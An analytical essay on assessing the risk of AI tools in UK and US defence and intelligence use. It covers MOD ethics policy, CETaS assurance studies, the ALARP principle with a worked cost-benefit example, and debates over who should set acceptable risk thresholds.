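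The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) explains that the ministry set out five ethical principles in its 2022 policy paper. The policy paper came out three months before the Turing report, so the report can't have been the source of the principles. "Understanding" and "reliability" come closest to predictability, but a system can be reliable on average even if its remaining failures are unpredictable.

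The Ministry of Defence was still putting the directive into practice in 2024. Its *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* record that "Responsible AI is not free" and that budgets must allow for training, skills and technical assurance. According to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*, each major organisation in the ministry now has a senior officer who oversees compliance with the ethical principles. In September 2024 these officers were still at an early stage of this work, according to the ministry's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 27 September 2024*, and officials were still writing guidance on what evidence project teams should provide.

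The second part of the directive is a toolkit for assessing ethical risks. *Supporting Resources*, a page for defence project teams, lists it as unavailable to the general public. Outsiders therefore can't check whether it includes an assessment of predictability, and any review of published policy has the same difficulty.

The proposals on certification, guidance and training most closely resemble those in *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a study of how analysts should present AI-derived intelligence to ministers and senior officials. GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, and the Joint Intelligence Organisation commissioned the study from CETaS. The study recommends guidance on describing uncertainty, training for analysts and decision-makers, optional expert briefings before high-stakes meetings, and formal accreditation of AI systems. CETaS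 also published the 2022 report, so a shared outlook could explain the overlap.

Accreditation would set minimum requirements for robustness, security and transparency, but not for predictability. It would also require a record of a system's bias and how its developers had mitigated it. Hughes and colleagues would have each organisation assure a system for the specific problem it faces, and would accredit that organisation's assurance process. This partly meets the report's aim of judging a system together with the people who use it.

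Their method of simplifying uncertainty works against that aim. Analysts would reduce the technical measures to two, the model's accuracy and its historic consistency, and combine these into one "statistical confidence" rating. For system B, a single rating would hide the link with night flying that makes it predictable. Hughes and colleagues answer that the analyst remains responsible for taking such limits into account, and that decision-makers can ask for more detail. But a minister who doesn't know about the night images is unlikely to ask about them, so a lot depends on the analyst.

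Hughes and colleagues interviewed or held focus groups with 30 people and ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials responded to invented AI outputs in a scenario about election security. The officials scrutinised the AI-derived intelligence much more than they would other sources. They had more confidence in AI's ability to identify events than to determine causes, and they wanted corroboration from sources they could interpret. Hughes and colleagues caution that the officials may have behaved differently because they knew researchers were watching.

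This is the opposite of the excessive trust that Tsamados and colleagues describe, but the two findings may come from different stages of use. The officials met an unfamiliar system in a single exercise, whereas excessive trust grows with a long record of success. Hughes and colleagues expect officials to want less assurance as they get used to AI, and suggest that the briefings may eventually become unnecessary. But if Tsamados and colleagues are right, operators are most likely to stop checking at that point. Hughes and colleagues also cite research in which machine-learning models degraded over time in 91% of cases, which is a reason to keep the briefings even after officials feel comfortable without them.

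CETaS returned to assurance in January 2026 with *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026). Assurance firms have little reason to test for qualities that their customers don't request. A customer such as the Ministry of Defence would therefore need to ask for a certificate of predictability and specify who must be able to predict what.

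## The proposed risk assessment

A buyer who can measure a system's predictability must still decide how much risk to accept. Taddeo and colleagues propose making that decision with an AI-specific risk assessment for human-machine teams, based on an adapted version of ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). ALARP comes from British workplace safety, where inspectors mostly apply it to familiar hazards with a long record of accidents.

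### Gross disproportion

The usual authority is *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a Court of Appeal case about a duty to prevent danger so far as "reasonably practicable". Lord Justice Asquith held that the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and can omit a safeguard only if there is "a gross disproportion between them". SHP's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* points out that this was a personal-injury claim, not a criminal case. The case also came 25 years before the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which made "reasonably practicable" central to employers' general duties.

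The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the regulator that enforces the Act, explains in *ALARP "at a glance"* that this differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis, in which one buys a safeguard only if its benefits exceed its costs. Under ALARP, one is presumed to buy it even at a net loss, unless one can show that its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefits. In HSE's extreme examples, £1 million is obviously disproportionate for sparing five people bruised knees, but obviously not for preventing an explosion that could kill 150.

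UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's view, puts the test as a formula. An organisation can leave a safeguard out if

cost ÷ benefit > DF

where DF, the "disproportion factor", is 1 or more and depends on such things as the size of the risk. HSE has no fixed method for choosing it, and the courts have given no authoritative guidance. Its nuclear inspectors start from figures that HSE gave to the Sizewell B power station inquiry in 1987: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

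Most decisions don't involve this calculation, because inspectors compare an organisation's precautions with established good practice. If a new technology has no established practice, the organisation has to weigh risk against cost from first principles. Even then, HSE does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as the sole argument.

### The three regions

Gross disproportion determines whether to add a safeguard. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) divides risks into three regions to decide whether the activity should go ahead at all. Unacceptable risks, at the top, rule out an activity whatever its benefits, unless someone can reduce them or there are exceptional reasons to continue. Broadly acceptable risks, at the bottom, are those that people treat as trivial in daily life. Tolerable risks, in between, are those that people accept for the sake of some benefit, provided that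 the organisation assesses them properly, keeps them as low as reasonably practicable and reviews them periodically.

HSE puts the lower boundary for risks of death at about one in a million per person per year. The upper boundary is one in 1,000 for workers and one in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. These are guidelines, and HSE says the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the death rate in construction was about one in 21,000. HSE (2025) is reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors but does not intend to change the principles of the three regions.

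### From workplaces to human-machine teams

HSE's boundaries can't simply carry over to national security, where a surprising output may lead to a wrongful search or a missed warning without causing any deaths, so an agency would have to set its own. In a hypothetical example, a team that uses a tool to sort foreign newspapers might fall in the broadly acceptable region, and a team that uses it to choose which intercepted messages an analyst reads first might be tolerable. A team that detains people based only on the tool's output would be unacceptable. All three teams could use identical software, which is a good reason to assess the team.

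Taddeo and colleagues argue that the higher the impact of the decisions a system supports, the greater the duty of care on those who design, develop and use it, and the lower the acceptable risk. A worse outcome already adds more to the expected loss, and their principle also lowers the limit on acceptable risk, so impact counts twice. Suppose one tool causes five harms a year costing £40,000 each, and another has a 5% chance each year of a single harm costing £4 million. Both have an expected annual loss of £200,000, but under their principle the second should face the stricter limit. HSE's rules of thumb have a similar effect. If a safeguard prevents £160,000 of expected loss, the organisation must spend up to £480,000 on it under a factor of 3, and up to £1.6 million under a factor of 10.

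High-impact decisions are often also those where going without the tool would do the most harm. An agency that expects an attack will want to use whatever might find the attackers. HSE allows for "exceptional reasons" and acknowledges that what is tolerable may differ between peace and war. The principle will therefore constrain an agency only if someone sets the limits before the emergency.

Taddeo later worked with Blanchard, Novelli and other colleagues on a version for weapons, *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*. They build on the 2022 report and compare their own tolerance thresholds to ALARP's three regions. In response to the International Committee of the Red Cross, which wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, they argue that predictability is a spectrum, so such a ban needs a cut-off, and that a highly unpredictable component with negligible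 effects might be acceptable.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A tool screens 100,000 messages a year for an intelligence agency. One message in 20,000 leads to a harm that nobody foresaw, at an average cost of £40,000, so the agency expects five harms a year and a loss of £200,000. A safeguard that costs £300,000 a year would prevent 80% of this loss, or £160,000.

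The cost is 1.9 times the benefit. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the safeguard, but with an illustrative disproportion limit of 3, ALARP requires it. Now suppose the agency isn't sure of the rate and thinks it could be ten times higher or lower:

| True rate of harm | Harms per year | Expected loss | Value of safeguard | Cost ÷ value | Required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | 50 | £2,000,000 | £1,600,000 | 0.2 | Yes |
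| 1 in 20,000 | 5 | £200,000 | £160,000 | 1.9 | Yes |
| 1 in 200,000 | 0.5 | £20,000 | £16,000 | 19 | No |

The safeguard saves five times its cost at the highest rate, but less than its cost at the lowest. The method needs a probability, which the predictability problem makes hard to estimate. Engineers can often work out how frequently a valve fails from the records of thousands of similar valves. A new AI system has no such record, and Carchidi (2026) points out in *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* that complex machine-learning models come without guarantees of performance.

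The other figures are no more certain. The agency can't estimate the cost of a harm it hasn't thought of, and it can't easily know that a safeguard stops 80% of such harms. If the safeguard stopped only 40%, it would be worth £80,000 at the central rate, and the ratio would rise to 3.75, above the limit. A filter against known errors may well do little about unknown ones. Requiring a person to confirm every action is more likely to catch them, because it doesn't depend on anyone having listed them.

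### Deciding without a reliable rate

The agency can make some progress without knowing the exact rate of harm. With a limit of 3, the safeguard is required if it is worth at least £100,000, which happens once the rate reaches about one in 32,000. The agency therefore only needs enough evidence to tell whether the rate is below that. To show with 95% confidence that it is, the agency would have to run about 96,000 representative messages through the tool with no unforeseen harm, because a tool with a rate of exactly one in 32,000 would pass this test only 5% of the time. That many messages is almost a year's traffic, and the testers would have to recognise a kind of harm that nobody had described to them.

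An agency that can't do this must include the safeguard, because the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to leave it out. HSE also does not treat "absence of evidence of risk" as evidence that there is none, and it expects stricter measures as uncertainty grows. Averaging over the possible rates supports this caution. Suppose the agency thinks there is a 94% chance that the true rate is the lowest in the table and a 6% chance that it is the highest. The average is still about 3.5 harms a year, most of it from the 6% chance of the highest rate. At that average, the safeguard is worth £111,000 and the ratio is 2.7, so the safeguard is required.

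Precaution also has a drawback, because anyone can justify almost any expense, or a ban, by imagining a catastrophe and giving it a small probability. HSE notes the criticism that planning for worst cases leads to systematic overestimates of risk. As a partial remedy, Blanchard and colleagues propose rating the strength of the "background knowledge" behind a probability, including the data, the assumptions and the agreement among experts. An estimate of one in 20,000 based on two million screened messages then counts for more than the same estimate based on a developer's guess. Decision-makers can use the rating to judge how far to trust an estimate, but it doesn't improve the estimate itself.

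Restricting how the team uses the tool is probably the strongest response, because it can work without a probability estimate. If the agency lets the tool trigger only quickly reversible steps, and this cuts the cost of each harm to £4,000, the loss is £200,000 even at the highest rate in the table, no more than the original central estimate. The restriction slows work and may cause the team to miss threats. It also has to cover harms that arise in ways nobody expected, so a broad limit on what the tool can affect is safer than a list of forbidden actions.

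Monitoring can then provide the missing rate. If the tool caused one harm in every 2,000 messages, it would cause about four in its first month, and the chance of a month with none would be under 2%, so a month without harm would be good evidence against the worst case. Telling the two lower rates apart would take about a year. But monitoring works only if people discover the harms, and a person whom an agency wrongly puts on a watch list may never learn of the mistake. It also cannot prevent the first harms, which is tolerable at £40,000 each but not for a mistaken missile launch. After a software update, much of the monitoring record may no longer apply.

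Taddeo and colleagues expect such a framework to help in practice, but they warn that it "alone would not be sufficient to identify and mitigate the risks". ALARP helps an organisation decide what to spend on a hazard it has already noticed. Identifying hazards depends on other work, such as the training and guidance that the report also recommends.

### Who sets the limit

The verdict in the example depends on the limit as much as on the rate. With a disproportion factor of 1.5 instead of 3, the agency could leave the safeguard out. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, discuss who makes such choices. They distinguish risk tolerance, the amount of risk that a society or individual will withstand, from a risk threshold, the level above which someone must act. Both are value judgements, and Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies and "AI safety" organisations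 have taken over making them because no public body has done so.

Khlaaf and West's model is Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later pioneered risk analysis. Starr held that in a democracy technologists should only quantify the risk, leaving elected and other public decision-makers to decide how much of it to accept. He recommended an upper bound for nuclear power of about one death a year per 10,000 people, the same as HSE's limit for the public. Khlaaf and West stress that this thinking developed during an arms race with the Soviet Union, whereas AI companies now cite a race with China as a reason for looser standards.

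Khlaaf and West call the weakening "safety revisionism", in which established terms still carry authority but no longer have their original meaning. In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a defined environment. The acceptable level of safety is set first, and the case shows that the system meets it. Khlaaf and West object that Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses safety cases to set targets, and that developers promise to avoid "large-scale catastrophe" without defining the term or giving a number. They also criticise the use of general benchmarks to support military applications. Aviation regulators, by comparison, certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements rather than using one test for all vehicles.

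For comparison, the report gives the safety integrity levels that engineers use for protective systems. The lowest level allows a protective system to fail between 1% and 10% of the times it is needed. The hypothetical safeguard fails 20% of the time, so it would not meet even that level. ALARP can therefore require a safeguard that still leaves a system well short of what engineers would demand elsewhere. An organisation that has adopted every proportionate safeguard must also check that the remaining risk is below the upper limit, but nobody has agreed on a limit for AI.

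Khlaaf and West also reject average human performance as the acceptable level, because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways than people do. They are right about the threshold, since a tool that makes fewer mistakes than an analyst could still make one that no analyst would. But an agency choosing between the tool and the analyst still has to compare how well they perform.

Their strongest point is that setting a limit on deaths or wrongful arrests is a political choice. Their claim that current practice resembles an autocracy is less convincing, since a company's safety policy doesn't bind a defence ministry, which can set stricter terms. They also concede that agreeing on thresholds can take years or decades, and armed forces are already using these systems.

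HSE's history suggests that public deliberation is feasible. Its criteria for accidents with many deaths came from a study of industrial sites at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed the reports, and ministers judged the risk after improvements to be just tolerable. Parliament could debate how many wrongful searches a screening tool may cause without learning which tool an agency uses. Enforcement would be harder. In the nuclear industry, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) checks whether operators meet the ALARP duty, and a court may make the final decision. A secret system would need a similarly independent inspector with clearance to see it.

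Agreement on an international limit is further off. Blanchard and colleagues also want a forum of many kinds of stakeholders to set thresholds for autonomous weapons through deliberation, but they acknowledge that it is hard to say who belongs to the "global community" that would decide.

### An American framework

The US Department of Defense has developed an approach that relies less on calculation. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) defines assurance as grounds for sufficient confidence that a system will achieve its intended outcomes, within a defined scope, "without introducing unacceptable risks". A development team states this as a claim, breaks it into smaller claims and collects evidence for each, such as test reports and records of the training data. The people responsible then decide whether to accept the case. The team also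 writes a plan for keeping the assurance valid, because the system's performance is likely to change after deployment.

Kapusta and colleagues list unpredictability among the main obstacles, because testers can't try every condition. They respond by counting gaps in the understanding of risks as part of the risk that decision-makers have to accept. In the message-screening example, a team would have to disclose that the rate of harm could be ten times its estimate, and a senior officer would have to accept that uncertainty or refuse the system. In ALARP practice, an organisation handles the same uncertainty with a sensitivity analysis like the table above, which it could more easily leave in an appendix.

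The British rule, ALARP, is stricter about safeguards. Under the American definition, the officer could judge an expected loss of £200,000 tolerable and approve the tool without the safeguard. Under ALARP, even if the loss were already tolerable, the agency would have to buy the safeguard or prove that its cost was grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The difference is smaller in practice, because the framework draws on a US military safety standard that calls for minimising hazards that engineers can't eliminate.

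Kapusta and colleagues want AI to be both safer and adopted faster, and they expect clear requirements to help with both. They let the developer choose the risk assessment method, and whether the risk is acceptable depends on the "risk tolerance" of the programme's stakeholders. Khlaaf and West's objection applies here, because those stakeholders may want the system in service and the people its mistakes would harm may have no say.
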